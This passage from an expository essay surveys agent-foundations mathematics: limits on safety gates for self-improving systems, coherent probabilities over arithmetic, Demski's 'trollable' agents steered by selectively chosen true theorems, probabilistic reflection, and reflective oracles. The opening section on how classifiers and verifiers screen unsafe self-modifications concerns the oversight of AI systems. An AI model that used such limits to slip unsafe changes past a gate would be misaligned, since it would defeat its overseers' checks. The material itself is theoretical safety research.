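These theorems concern the worst case. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks how a gate performs on average if it classifies changes as safe or unsafe from their statistical features. These features overlap, so the gate sometimes makes mistakes. Scrivens wants the gate to keep accepting safe changes forever while the expected total number of unsafe changes it accepts stays finite. This requires the chance of accepting an unsafe change to shrink over time. If it shrinks like 1/n<sup>p</sup> at step n, for some p greater than 1, the chance of accepting a safe change shrinks so quickly that the expected total number of safe changes accepted is finite too.

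This impossibility result doesn't cover every way of reducing the risk, but Scrivens also gives a limit that covers all of them for any fixed number of steps. For example, a classifier allowed to let through one unsafe change on average in a million steps can accept at most about 87 safe changes, whereas a gate that verifies safety could accept about 500,000.

The comparison favours verification partly by definition, since Scrivens assumes that a verifier never accepts an unsafe change. To build such a verifier, Scrivens proposes accepting a change only if the new parameters stay within a certain distance of parameters known to be safe. That distance is calculated from the safety margin and a bound on how quickly behaviour can change as the parameters do. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 147,456 parameters allowed to change, the verifier accepted 35 per cent of the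 safe changes and none of the unsafe ones. That result depends on an estimate of the bound, since Scrivens could prove the bound only for at most 17,408 parameters.

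## Coherent probabilities for the sentences of arithmetic

In the dam example, Agent 1 couldn't approve Agent 0 because it couldn't prove that their shared proof system was consistent. If Agent 1 could be 99.9 per cent confident that the system was consistent, it could treat Agent 0 as 99.9 per cent likely to keep the valve shut, and decide whether the remaining risk was worth taking. To do so, it would need to assign probabilities to sentences of arithmetic, including those it can neither prove nor refute.

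Philosophers were looking for such probabilities long before anyone designed a proof-based agent, because they wanted a theory of how evidence supports hypotheses. According to *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982), Rudolf Carnap was the first to set up a programme for defining probabilities on the sentences of a formal language. Carnap's language had no quantifiers, so it couldn't express the claim that every number has some property. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, moved to languages with "for all" and "there exists", such as the language of PA.

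Hilary Putnam wanted this project to use a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and to assign probabilities that are accessible, ideally computable by a machine. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that these two aims conflict once the language includes arithmetic.

### Coherence as a mixture of complete theories

Suppose an assignment P gives every sentence of arithmetic a number from 0 to 1. By the definition in *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016), P is coherent over PA if it meets two conditions:

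1. If PA proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

Other familiar rules follow from these. Because φ and ¬φ exclude each other and PA proves φ ∨ ¬φ, their probabilities add up to 1. A sentence that PA refutes therefore gets probability 0. If PA proves φ → ψ, then φ and ¬ψ exclude each other, so P(φ) + P(¬ψ) is at most 1, and P(φ) is at most P(ψ). Two sentences that PA proves equivalent therefore get the same probability. PA proves that Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to Con(PA), so a coherent agent must give both the same probability, but the conditions don't determine what that probability is.

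Gaifman's theorem describes all the coherent assignments. A theory is complete if, for every sentence, it contains either that sentence or its negation. PA is not complete, but it has infinitely many complete and consistent extensions.

By Gaifman's theorem, every coherent assignment P over PA corresponds to a probability measure on the complete consistent extensions of PA, where P(φ) is the measure of the set of extensions that contain φ.

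Getting from the measure to the assignment is easy. Condition 1 holds because every extension contains all of PA's theorems, and condition 2 holds because no extension contains two sentences that exclude each other.

For the other direction, one can use P to build an extension at random. The construction goes through a list of all the sentences and adds each one with the probability P gives it conditional on the choices so far. Otherwise it adds the sentence's negation. Any finite set of choices that can come up has positive probability, so PA doesn't refute it. The finished theory is therefore consistent, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of its sentences. The chance that the theory contains φ is P(φ).

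A coherent agent therefore distributes its probability over complete theories, each of which proves or disproves every sentence of arithmetic. Exactly one of these theories consists of the sentences that are true of the ordinary numbers, but neither condition requires the agent to give that theory a probability above zero.

### Coherent and wrong

If PA is consistent, then so is PA + ¬Con(PA), which therefore has a complete consistent extension. An agent can put 99 per cent of its probability on that extension and remain coherent, even though it is then 99 per cent sure that PA is inconsistent.

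PA proves of each ordinary number that it isn't the code of a proof of 0 = 1, so the agent is certain of each of these sentences. It is also 99 per cent sure that some number is the code of such a proof. These beliefs are coherent because the two conditions relate only finitely many sentences at a time, and no finite set of the agent's certainties contradicts ¬Con(PA).

Such an agent would pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a search for a contradiction in PA ever succeeds. If PA is consistent, the ticket never pays out, but the agent learns nothing from this because it already gave probability 1 to each negative result of the search. If the proof system were PA and Agent 1 had these beliefs, it would refuse to build Agent 0 because it would expect Agent 0 to flood the town.

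In 1907 Bertrand Russell raised a similar difficulty for coherence theories of truth when he pointed out that a false proposition can cohere with a suitable set of other propositions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with one set, and "Jane Austen died in her bed" coheres with another. A coherence theorist has to explain why only the second proposition is true, but can't say that its set fits the facts without giving up the theory. Choosing the most comprehensive set doesn't work if several are equally comprehensive. The complete extensions of PA are equally comprehensive, because each of them settles every sentence of arithmetic.

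The usual reply is that truth is coherence with a specified set, such as the propositions people actually believe, and nobody believes the set in which Austen was hanged. Walker objected in 1989 that this reply depends on "people believe this set" being true, which by the theory's own standard also means cohering with some set. But the set in which Austen was hanged can include the claim that people believe it. Coherence theorists can answer that there is a fact about what people believe, and that this is compatible with their account of what makes propositions true, including propositions about belief.

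Applied to arithmetic, the reply would favour Con(PA), because most people who have considered the question believe that PA is consistent. But it does not help an agent that takes its own beliefs as the specified set, since those beliefs may include ¬Con(PA). Researchers who use coherence only as a constraint on belief avoid this dispute, but they still need a further reason to prefer one coherent assignment to another.

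### Why no program is coherent over PA

Although coherence is too weak to guarantee true beliefs, it is also too strong for any computer to achieve.

Suppose a program could compute a coherent assignment P to any desired accuracy. A second program, S, could then estimate the probability of any given sentence to within 1/4 and output "yes" if the estimate is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. S would always give an answer. It would output "yes" for every theorem of PA, since theorems have probability 1, and "no" for every sentence that PA refutes. Its answers for other sentences don't matter.

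No program can do this if PA is consistent. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D for which PA proves

D ↔ "S outputs 'no' when given D".

1. Suppose S outputs "no" when given D. PA can verify this by tracing the computation, so PA proves D. But S outputs "yes" for every theorem.
2. Suppose S outputs "yes" when given D. PA can verify this too, so it proves that S doesn't output "no", and therefore refutes D. But S outputs "no" for every sentence that PA refutes.

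Either answer leads to a contradiction, so S doesn't exist, and no computable assignment is coherent over PA. Logicians call the theorems and the refutable sentences recursively inseparable, meaning that no program that always answers can accept every theorem and reject every refutable sentence.

Coherence would also be the wrong standard for an agent with limited time. A coherent agent is already certain of the result of every computation that finishes, because PA proves all such results. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner that wants to know which of two programs will run faster on some data, without taking the time to run both. A coherent assignment can't represent this uncertainty, only what the reasoner would believe after thinking forever. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, because standard probability theory treats people as though they had already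 worked out every consequence of their beliefs.

### Gaifman's condition

A third condition rules out the agent that is almost sure PA is inconsistent. Gaifman's condition requires the probability of "some number has property F" to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of 0, 1, ..., n has F. Equivalently,

P(∀x F(x)) = the limit of P(F(0) ∧ F(1) ∧ ... ∧ F(n)) as n grows.

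Let F(x) be "x is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". PA proves F(0), F(1) and every other instance, so each finite conjunction has probability 1. Gaifman's condition then gives Con(PA) probability 1. The condition prevents the earlier mistake by assigning probability 0 to the case where every ordinary number has F but some nonstandard number lacks it.

Gaifman and Snir wanted to assign probabilities to claims about the world, and they used arithmetic to state those claims. They added "empirical" predicates to arithmetic, so that H(13), for example, might mean that the thirteenth toss of a coin lands heads. All their possible worlds contain exactly the ordinary numbers, with the same addition and multiplication, but the results of the coin tosses vary from world to world.

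Gaifman's condition matters for learning from experience. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.1 to the hypothesis that every toss lands heads. After n heads in a row, its probability for the hypothesis is 0.1 divided by the probability it originally gave to those n heads. If the original probability of n heads falls towards 0.1 as n grows, as Gaifman's condition requires, the agent approaches certainty that all the tosses land heads. If it levels off at 0.4, the agent's probability for the hypothesis never rises above 25 per cent, however many heads it sees. The other 75 per cent belongs to nonstandard models in which every toss with an ordinary number lands heads and some toss with a nonstandard number lands tails.

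Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, prove a general version of this. An agent can come to believe a universal hypothesis by checking its instances only if the hypothesis starts with a positive probability and the probability that its first n instances are all true converges to that probability as n grows.

The condition forces the agent to give probability 0 to some consistent sentences, including ¬Con(PA). Gaifman and Snir call such assignments dogmatic, because no evidence can raise a probability of 0. Hutter and colleagues likewise show that an agent meeting the condition cannot give every satisfiable sentence a positive probability. They instead require a positive probability only for sentences that are true in some model where, roughly speaking, the language has names for enough objects to tell different functions apart.

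Gaifman and Snir prove that, under fairly general conditions, two people who are dogmatic about the same sentences will almost surely approach agreement as they gather evidence. This result applies to coins and other empirical matters but not to learning arithmetic, because their framework gives every true sentence of pure arithmetic probability 1 from the start.

### How far from computable?

Fixing the ordinary numbers in this way makes the assignment much harder to compute. Mercier and colleagues prove that any assignment on the language of arithmetic that is coherent over PA and meets Gaifman's condition gives probability 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one.

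The proof works upwards from the simplest sentences. PA correctly decides every sentence whose quantifiers range only up to some fixed number, so coherence gives these sentences the right values. For a sentence "some number has F", the proof assumes that all the instances F(0), F(1) and so on already have the right values. If one of them is true, it has probability 1, so the whole sentence does too. If none is true, they all have probability 0, so every finite disjunction of them also has probability 0, and by Gaifman's condition so does the whole sentence. This also covers "every number has F", which is the negation of "some number lacks F", and repeating the step covers sentences with any number of quantifiers.

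An assignment of this kind leaves no uncertainty about arithmetic. No formula of arithmetic can define it, because "x has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The same argument applies to the richer language that includes coins. Any assignment that fixes the interpretation of arithmetic to the ordinary numbers is therefore undefinable in arithmetic, and so far from computable.

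Gaifman and Snir knew about this problem and proposed calling an assignment definable if a formula defines its values on the simplest empirical sentences, which are built without quantifiers from claims such as "toss 13 lands heads". These values determine the values of all other sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that this leaves out most of what the rich language was for, since a formula that defines the agent's beliefs about individual tosses doesn't define its beliefs about arithmetic.

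Mercier and colleagues show that dropping only Gaifman's condition doesn't help, because it already follows from the assumption that every possible world contains exactly the ordinary numbers. They drop that assumption as well, and keep only the two coherence conditions stated in terms of what PA proves.

This weaker framework does allow definable assignments. Following an observation by Solomon Feferman, one can go through all the sentences in order, adding each one to PA if the theory so far doesn't refute it, and adding its negation if it does. The result is a complete consistent theory, and giving its members probability 1 and all other sentences probability 0 is coherent. Evidence can't change probabilities of 0 or 1, but it can change those given by a weighted mixture of several such theories, which is also coherent.

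No program can carry out this construction exactly, because it would have to establish that certain refutations don't exist. But it can assume there is no refutation until it finds one, and then correct its choices. Its output for any given sentence changes only finitely many times, so the assignment is computable in the limit. Nobody can tell from the current output whether it is final or how far it is from the right answer. Mercier and colleagues consider such an assignment no more useful to finite beings than one those beings couldn't define at all. They also prove that no coherent assignment lets a program approach all the probabilities steadily from below, or all of them steadily from above, so one can't do much better.

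A computable agent might still try to learn universal truths gradually, becoming more confident that every number has F as it checks more of them. In 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved an unexpected limit on this approach, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014) summarises. Suppose that an agent's computable probabilities converge to 1 for every true sentence of the form "every number has F", where a program can check F. Given some plausible coherence properties, its probabilities for some short, true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that ..." must converge to arbitrarily low values. The twin prime conjecture has this second form, because it states that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2.

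### Steering an agent with true statements

An agent could meet a weaker requirement, coherence with respect to propositional logic only, which is the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". It would treat a sentence that begins with a quantifier as a single unit. A program can check propositional relations between sentences, so these probabilities can be computable. Whenever somebody proves a theorem, the agent updates on it by Bayes' rule, as it would on other evidence.

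Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that whoever chooses the theorems this agent is given can push its beliefs almost anywhere without telling it anything false.

Suppose the agent gives A and B probability 1/2 each and treats them as independent. Each of the four combinations of truth values then has probability 1/4. Learning "A implies B" eliminates the combination in which A is true and B is false.

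| | At first | After learning "A implies B" | After learning B as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A but not B | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| B but not A | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Total for A** | **1/2** | **1/3** | **1/2** |

The odds of A have gone from 1:1 to 1:2. In general, learning "A implies B" multiplies the odds of A by P(B given A), so they at least halve if P(B given A) is at most 1/2. Demski compares this to losing some confidence in the axiom of choice, a standard axiom of set theory, on learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox. According to the paradox, one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the size of the original.

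The troll repeatedly needs suitable Bs, and it takes them from the theorems of PA, because if B is a theorem, then so is "A implies B", whatever A is. Some theorem B must have P(B given A) of at most 1/2. Otherwise, every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given A, and every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2, since its negation is a theorem. If a program can calculate the agent's probabilities exactly as fractions, it could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible.

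After the update, the agent's probabilities are still computable, so the troll can find another B and halve the odds again. Ten rounds take A from 50 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. To push A back up, the troll does the same thing with ¬A. If A is undecidable, the troll can keep this up for ever, and the agent's belief never settles. If A is decidable, the agent may be almost certain of the wrong answer until somebody finds the proof. (This version of the argument is due mainly to Scott Garrabrant. Demski's own version was for an agent that updates on "B is provable", and he found that a troll can steer that agent too.)

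The last column of the table shows that the troll's effect depends on what it leaves out. The simplest proof of "A implies B" is a proof of B, and if the troll had announced B, the probability of A would have returned to 1/2. A commenter suggested a theorem prover that always follows "A implies B" with "not A implies B", which should keep the agent's belief within a certain range. Those two statements together are equivalent to B.

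Demski worried more about agents misleading themselves than about hostile outsiders. An agent has to decide which proofs to look for, and searching in a bad order could have the same effect as a troll. One remedy raised in discussion is for the agent to consider how its source selects theorems, just as someone shown only blue balls from a ball pit should ask whether they were chosen for their color. Demski didn't yet know how to model this.

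He was also reluctant to give up Bayesian updating. He argued that an agent that revised its beliefs in some other way would want to change itself into one that updated by Bayes' rule, even though the change would make it easier to manipulate.

### The untrollable mathematician

Sam Eisenstat, who found the Troll Bridge problem, then constructed a prior that keeps Bayesian updating and resists the troll. Demski describes it in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The agent treats each theorem it sees as the next announcement in a sequence, and updates both on the theorem's truth and on the fact that this particular theorem came next.

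The prior starts with a positive weight μ(A) for every sentence A, and the weights add up to 1. The agent imagines that nature draws sentences at random according to these weights and announces them one by one, skipping any that contradict earlier announcements by propositional logic alone. The agent's probability for A is the chance that A is ever announced. A program can calculate this probability to any desired accuracy.

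Suppose the announcements so far are compatible with both A and ¬A. Then the next announcement is A with probability at least μ(A), so the agent's probability for A is at least μ(A). Likewise, the next announcement is ¬A with probability at least μ(¬A), so the agent's probability for A is at most 1 − μ(¬A). If μ(A) and μ(¬A) are both 0.01, no sequence of true implications can push the probability of A below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent, whereas the simpler agent's probability fell below 0.1 per cent after ten rounds.

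The agent's probabilities also converge, whatever order the theorems arrive in. If the announcements never decide a sentence A, there is a finite set of undecided sentences that includes A and has almost all the weight of the undecided sentences. Eventually, the announcements have revealed every relation between members of this set that they ever will. A later theorem may connect A to a sentence outside the set, but the agent thinks nature will almost certainly announce A or ¬A before reaching that sentence, so the new connection hardly changes its belief. The limit depends only on which sentences nature eventually announces. If these include every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent over PA.

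*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* calls this prior "a rather fundamental advance" and looks for a version that draws programs, each of which lists sentences, instead of drawing single sentences. This would let the agent give positive probability to certain infinite patterns.

The protection is limited. Since the weights add up to 1, fewer than a hundred sentences can have a weight above 0.01. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn account of the result, pointed out that for any such threshold a troll can still cause wide swings in the probabilities of all but finitely many sentences. The agent also never learns that somebody is selecting the announcements. However one-sided they have been, it expects the next one to be another random draw from the same weights.

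The prior does not prevent the mistake about PA's consistency either. If PA is consistent, it never refutes ¬Con(PA), so the agent's probability for that sentence never falls below μ(¬Con(PA)), even after the agent has seen every theorem of PA.

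## Probabilities in place of a truth predicate

An agent that has to trust itself or its successor needs beliefs about its own beliefs as well as about arithmetic. The belief "Whatever I believe is true" would be especially useful, but by Tarski's theorem the agent's language can't define its own truth predicate. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed a partial substitute at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop. Their paper, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, shows that a language can describe the probabilities of its own sentences almost exactly.

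*Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) explains why MIRI wanted an alternative to the two usual responses to Tarski's theorem. One response is a tower of languages, each with a truth predicate for the language below, but an agent using any one of these languages still can't discuss the truth of its own sentences. The other is to treat the Liar sentence as undefined, meaning neither true nor false. The language then has no way to test whether a sentence is undefined, and many harmless self-referential sentences are undefined too. The second approach can also be applied to probabilities. In *How to express self-referential probability*, the language may include nothing about a sentence's probability except that it is between 0 and 1 inclusive.

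### Almost exact self-knowledge

The agent's language is that of a theory T, such as the set theory ZFC, with an added symbol P. P(φ) is the probability the agent actually gives to a sentence φ, and P⌜φ⌝ is the expression in its language meant to refer to that number. The agent's probabilities are coherent, and it gives every theorem of T probability 1. These conditions don't guarantee that its beliefs about itself are accurate, because it could give φ probability 1 while being certain that P⌜φ⌝ is 0.

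Ideally, the agent would assign probability 1 to the sentence a < P⌜φ⌝ < b if and only if P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, but *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows that this rule brings back the Liar paradox. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence G equivalent to P⌜G⌝ < 1, the claim that G's own probability is below 1. By the rule, P(G) is below 1 if and only if the agent assigns probability 1 to P⌜G⌝ < 1. But that sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) is below 1 if and only if it is 1.

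Christiano and his co-authors keep only one direction of the rule.

**Probabilistic reflection principle.** For every sentence φ of the extended language and all rational numbers a and b, if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P⌜φ⌝ < b) = 1.

If the agent gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 0.8, for example, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.7999 and 0.8001, but it doesn't have to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.8. The principle also implies that if the agent gives any positive probability to P⌜φ⌝ being in a closed interval, then P(φ) is in that interval. Any error the agent makes about its own probabilities is therefore smaller than every positive rational number.

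Now let H be a sentence equivalent to P⌜H⌝ < 0.3, or "my probability is below 0.3".

1. Suppose P(H) > 0.3. The agent is then certain that P⌜H⌝ > 0.3, and so certain that H is false. But then P(H) = 0, a contradiction.
2. Suppose P(H) < 0.3. The agent is then certain that P⌜H⌝ < 0.3, and so certain that H is true. But then P(H) = 1, a contradiction.
3. Therefore P(H) = 0.3.

The same argument works for any threshold p above 0 and up to 1, so the sentence "my probability is below p" must have probability exactly p. H leads to no contradiction because the agent doesn't know whether its probability for H is below 0.3. It gives probability 0.3 to that value being a tiny amount below 0.3, and probability 0.7 to it being at 0.3 or a tiny amount above.

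The threshold in G is 1, and the agent gives G probability 1, so it is certain that its probability for G is below 1. This belief is false, but the error is infinitesimal, because the agent is also certain that the probability is above 0.999, 0.9999, and so on.

### Why such probabilities exist

A graph shows why the principle works for H. The horizontal axis shows a candidate value x for P(H), and the vertical axis shows the probabilities H could have for an agent that knows x only to within an arbitrarily small error. If x is below 0.3, H must have probability 1, and if x is above 0.3, it must have probability 0. If x is exactly 0.3, the agent can't tell whether x is below, at or above 0.3, so any probability from 0 to 1 is allowed. The graph therefore has a vertical segment at x = 0.3, which crosses the diagonal where both values are 0.3. An agent that knew x exactly would have to give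 H probability 0 at x = 0.3, so the graph would have no vertical segment and would never meet the diagonal.

The general proof finds such a crossing for all sentences at once. Let A be the set of coherent assignments on the extended language that give T probability 1. For each assignment Q in A, let f(Q) be the set of assignments in A that give probability 1 to every statement in the language of the form a < P⌜φ⌝ < b for which Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b. An assignment P satisfies the reflection principle exactly when P belongs to f(P).

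Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a P exists, given the following facts.

- A is nonempty, convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and compact, which roughly means that sequences in A can't escape from it.
- Each f(Q) is nonempty, because one can take a model of T and interpret the symbol P as Q. It is convex because if two assignments are certain of everything on the list, so is any mixture of them.
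- The graph of f has no missing limit points. Suppose that assignments Q<sub>n</sub> approach Q, and that R<sub>n</sub> in f(Q<sub>n</sub>) approach R. If Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Q<sub>n</sub>(φ) for all large n. Each of those R<sub>n</sub> is certain of the corresponding statement, and so R is too.

The last point depends on the strict inequalities. If the lists contained exact values, Q<sub>n</sub>(φ) could approach 0.3 without ever reaching it, and R<sub>n</sub> would never have to assign probability 1 to the value 0.3.

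The 2013 paper concludes that Tarski's theorem is in some sense an artifact of demanding infinite precision. This fairly describes how the agent avoids the Liar, but P is far from being a truth predicate. The existence proof also works if T is PA + ¬Con(PA), with rational numbers coded in the usual way, so an agent can have almost perfect knowledge of its own probabilities and still be certain of ¬Con(PA), a false sentence of arithmetic.

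### What an agent still can't do

The proof doesn't show how to calculate P. If T contains PA, no program can calculate it, because no computable assignment of probabilities is coherent over PA. P is also a new symbol, so the theorem doesn't provide a formula in the original language that defines the agent's probabilities.

The reflection principle conflicts with Gaifman's condition, which rules out being certain that some number has a property while also being certain, of each particular number, that it doesn't. The agent is certain that P⌜G⌝ is below 1. T proves that any number below 1 is also below 1 − 1/n for some n, so the agent is certain that such an n exists for P⌜G⌝. But for each particular n, the reflection principle makes the agent certain that P⌜G⌝ is above 1 − 1/n. An agent that satisfies the principle therefore lacks this form of countable additivity, even if all its beliefs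 about ordinary arithmetic are true.

The agent also can't be certain that the principle holds in general. If it were, and it also assumed that it gives provably equivalent sentences the same probability, it would contradict itself. It is certain that P⌜G⌝ < 1, so by the general principle it would be certain that it gives the sentence "P⌜G⌝ < 1" probability 1. Since that sentence is equivalent to G, it would also be certain that P⌜G⌝ = 1. The designer can thus know something about the agent's reliability that the agent can't fully accept, much as in the Löbian obstacle. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* describes it as unknown whether some weaker principle could be useful, true of P, and assigned probability 1 by P.

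The failure of Gaifman's condition matters when the agent has to act. In the procrastination paradox, each version of an agent leaves a button for its successor to press, and nobody presses it. An agent that satisfies the reflection principle could be certain that somebody will press the button at some step, but also certain for each particular step that nobody will press it then. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reports that Christiano's logic fails in this way. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a related theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that the proof systems in the original paradox have only nonstandard models.

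The principle also does not solve the five-and-ten problem. If the agent assigns probability 0 to taking the ten-dollar bill, its expected utility given that action is still undefined.

### Axioms for beliefs about one's own beliefs

The 2013 paper is about what can be true of an agent's probabilities. Another question is which principles about its probabilities an agent could safely use as axioms. In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) propose a basic system called RKf. Its probability symbol, Pr, is "typefree", meaning that it applies to sentences that contain Pr themselves. RKf has the usual rules for adding probabilities and a rule called Necessitation, which allows one to infer Pr(φ) = 1 from a proof of φ.

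RKf leaves out Factivity, the principle that if Pr(φ) = 1, then φ is true. Together with Necessitation, Factivity would lead to a contradiction closely related to the Liar. The omission is easier to accept for probability than for truth, since a rational person may be certain of something and still be wrong. The agent described above is certain of something false about its probability for G.

RKf becomes inconsistent if one adds the axiom that an agent certain of φ is also certain that it is certain of φ. The proof uses a sentence λ equivalent to Pr(λ) ≠ 1.

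1. Suppose Pr(λ) = 1. By the new axiom, the statement "Pr(λ) = 1" has probability 1.
2. RKf proves that this statement implies ¬λ, so by Necessitation the implication has probability 1. Hence Pr(¬λ) = 1, which contradicts Pr(λ) = 1.
3. The system has therefore proved Pr(λ) ≠ 1, which is equivalent to λ.
4. By Necessitation, Pr(λ) = 1, which contradicts line 3.

Cieśliński and colleagues obtain a similar result for the axiom that if Pr(φ) is below 1, the agent is certain that Pr(φ) is below 1. This axiom is a special case of the 2013 reflection principle, with b = 1 and a below 0. Their result is compatible with the 2013 theorem, which only makes the principle true of P. The contradiction arises when the agent uses the principle as an axiom and applies Necessitation to its consequences. One principle of this kind that can be added to RKf without contradiction is that if an agent is certain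 that it is certain of φ, then it is certain of φ.

A system still has difficulty trusting its own proofs even if trust requires only that what it proves has probability 1, not that it is true. No consistent system that contains RKf can prove "whatever this system proves has probability 1". Such a system proves that a contradiction has probability 0, so with this principle it would also prove that the contradiction has no proof. It would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

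A similar problem affects deference to one's future beliefs, which is a natural probabilistic form of trust in a successor. In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed that an agent's probability for φ, given that its later probability for φ will be a, should be a. An everyday objection is that someone who expects to take a drug tomorrow that will make them confident they can fly shouldn't become more confident of it today. Van Fraassen considered the same principle uncontroversial when applied to present probabilities, but Cieśliński and colleagues prove that this version is inconsistent with RKf.

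Their proof again uses a sentence λ equivalent to Pr(λ) < 1. If the agent gave any positive probability to Pr(λ) = 1, the principle would require it to be certain of λ conditional on Pr(λ) = 1, which makes λ false. So the agent gives probability 0 to Pr(λ) = 1, which is equivalent to ¬λ. Hence Pr(λ) = 1, and by Necessitation the agent is certain that Pr(λ) = 1, which contradicts its giving that statement probability 0. The original principle faces the same problem, because an agent that learns nothing overnight may have the same probabilities tomorrow as today. Campbell-Moore has shown that replacing the exact value a with a range doesn't remove the inconsistency.

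All of RKf's theorems are true under a suitable interpretation in the ordinary numbers, but RKf isn't a theory of logical uncertainty. One of its axiom schemes gives a purely mathematical sentence probability 1 exactly when the sentence is true, so the agent is uncertain only about sentences that involve its own probabilities or, if one extends the language, empirical facts.

A second system, RKσ, adds Gaifman's condition as an axiom. It is consistent, and all its purely mathematical theorems are true, but it is ω-inconsistent. For some property, RKσ proves that some number has the property, but also proves of 0, 1, 2 and every other particular number that it doesn't. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as a contradiction and reject RKσ as a basis for further work.

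### Oracles that answer some questions at random

Programs that try to predict one another run into the same paradoxes. In matching pennies, a deterministic program that could predict its opponent perfectly would always win, but the two programs can't both always win. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solve this with an imaginary device, called an oracle, that both programs can consult. Either can ask it whether a program M, which may itself consult the oracle, returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle always answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

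Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program's own probability of returning 1 is greater than 0.5, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and at the threshold either answer is allowed. With a threshold of 0.3, the oracle must answer yes 70 per cent of the time. These are the same odds as for the sentence H, but here they describe actual random answers. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can handle all such questions consistently, again using a version of Kakutani's theorem.

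An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, without running the other programs in its world, which might in turn run the agent. Let u<sub>0</sub> and u<sub>1</sub> be the utilities of the two actions, each between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that returns 1 with probability (u<sub>1</sub> − u<sub>0</sub> + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether that probability is greater than 1/2. It takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if the answer is no. For example, if action 0 yields $20 with utility 0.8 and action 1 yields $15 with utility 0.6, the probability is 0.4 and the agent takes the $20. When outcomes are random, the same comparison works for expected utilities.

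Spurious proofs don't arise here because the agent uses causal decision theory. The designer has to supply the agent's model of what each action causes, so using the oracle doesn't explain where counterfactuals come from.

When several such agents play a game, they always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. For every Nash equilibrium, some oracle leads the agents to play it. In matching pennies, each agent plays heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of the agent defect, whereas two FairBots cooperate.

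Reflective oracles don't solve the procrastination paradox either. Let B<sub>n</sub> be a program that returns 1 if agent n presses the button and otherwise runs B<sub>n+1</sub>. If no agent ever presses the button, B<sub>n</sub> never stops. The probability the oracle assigns to a program returning 1 must be at least the true probability, and at most the probability that the program doesn't return 0. For a program that never stops, these limits are 0 and 1, so the oracle can answer as if every B<sub>n</sub> were certain to return 1. Each agent then sees no advantage in pressing the button itself, and *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* points out that it's possible that none ever does.

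### Learning what other players will do

The proof that reflective oracles exist doesn't show how to build one. For certain finite sets of questions, one can calculate suitable answers by finding a Nash equilibrium of a specially built game. In a 2016 paper, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein showed that some reflective oracle for all questions is computable in the limit, meaning that a program can make successive guesses that converge to its values.

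In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extend that work to the grain of truth problem, which Kalai and Lehrer posed in 1993. Each player in a long game starts with beliefs about the others' strategies and chooses the best response to those beliefs. To learn what the others are doing, a player must have given their actual strategies positive probability at the start. But those strategies are also best responses to beliefs about the other players. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

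Small classes of strategies are easy to find. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one such class contains the strategies that cooperate until a chosen round or until someone defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects opponents to use strategies from this class does best by using one too. The class of all strategies is too large, because there are uncountably many and no useful prior covers them all.

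Wyeth and colleagues use the strategies that a program can compute with access to a reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy and the best responses to every reasonable prior over the class. In a repeated game with known rules, the players' behaviour eventually comes within any chosen margin of a Nash equilibrium. The 2016 paper claimed to solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem, but Wyeth and colleagues say it neither stated nor proved the solution quite correctly.

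The players don't have to know the rules of the game. When they don't, the paper uses Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts as if it were true. In any computable game, the probability that a player's strategy is within a chosen margin of the best response approaches 1. Wyeth and colleagues also construct an agent that has consistent beliefs about its own policy and relies on predictions of its own behaviour instead of planning ahead.

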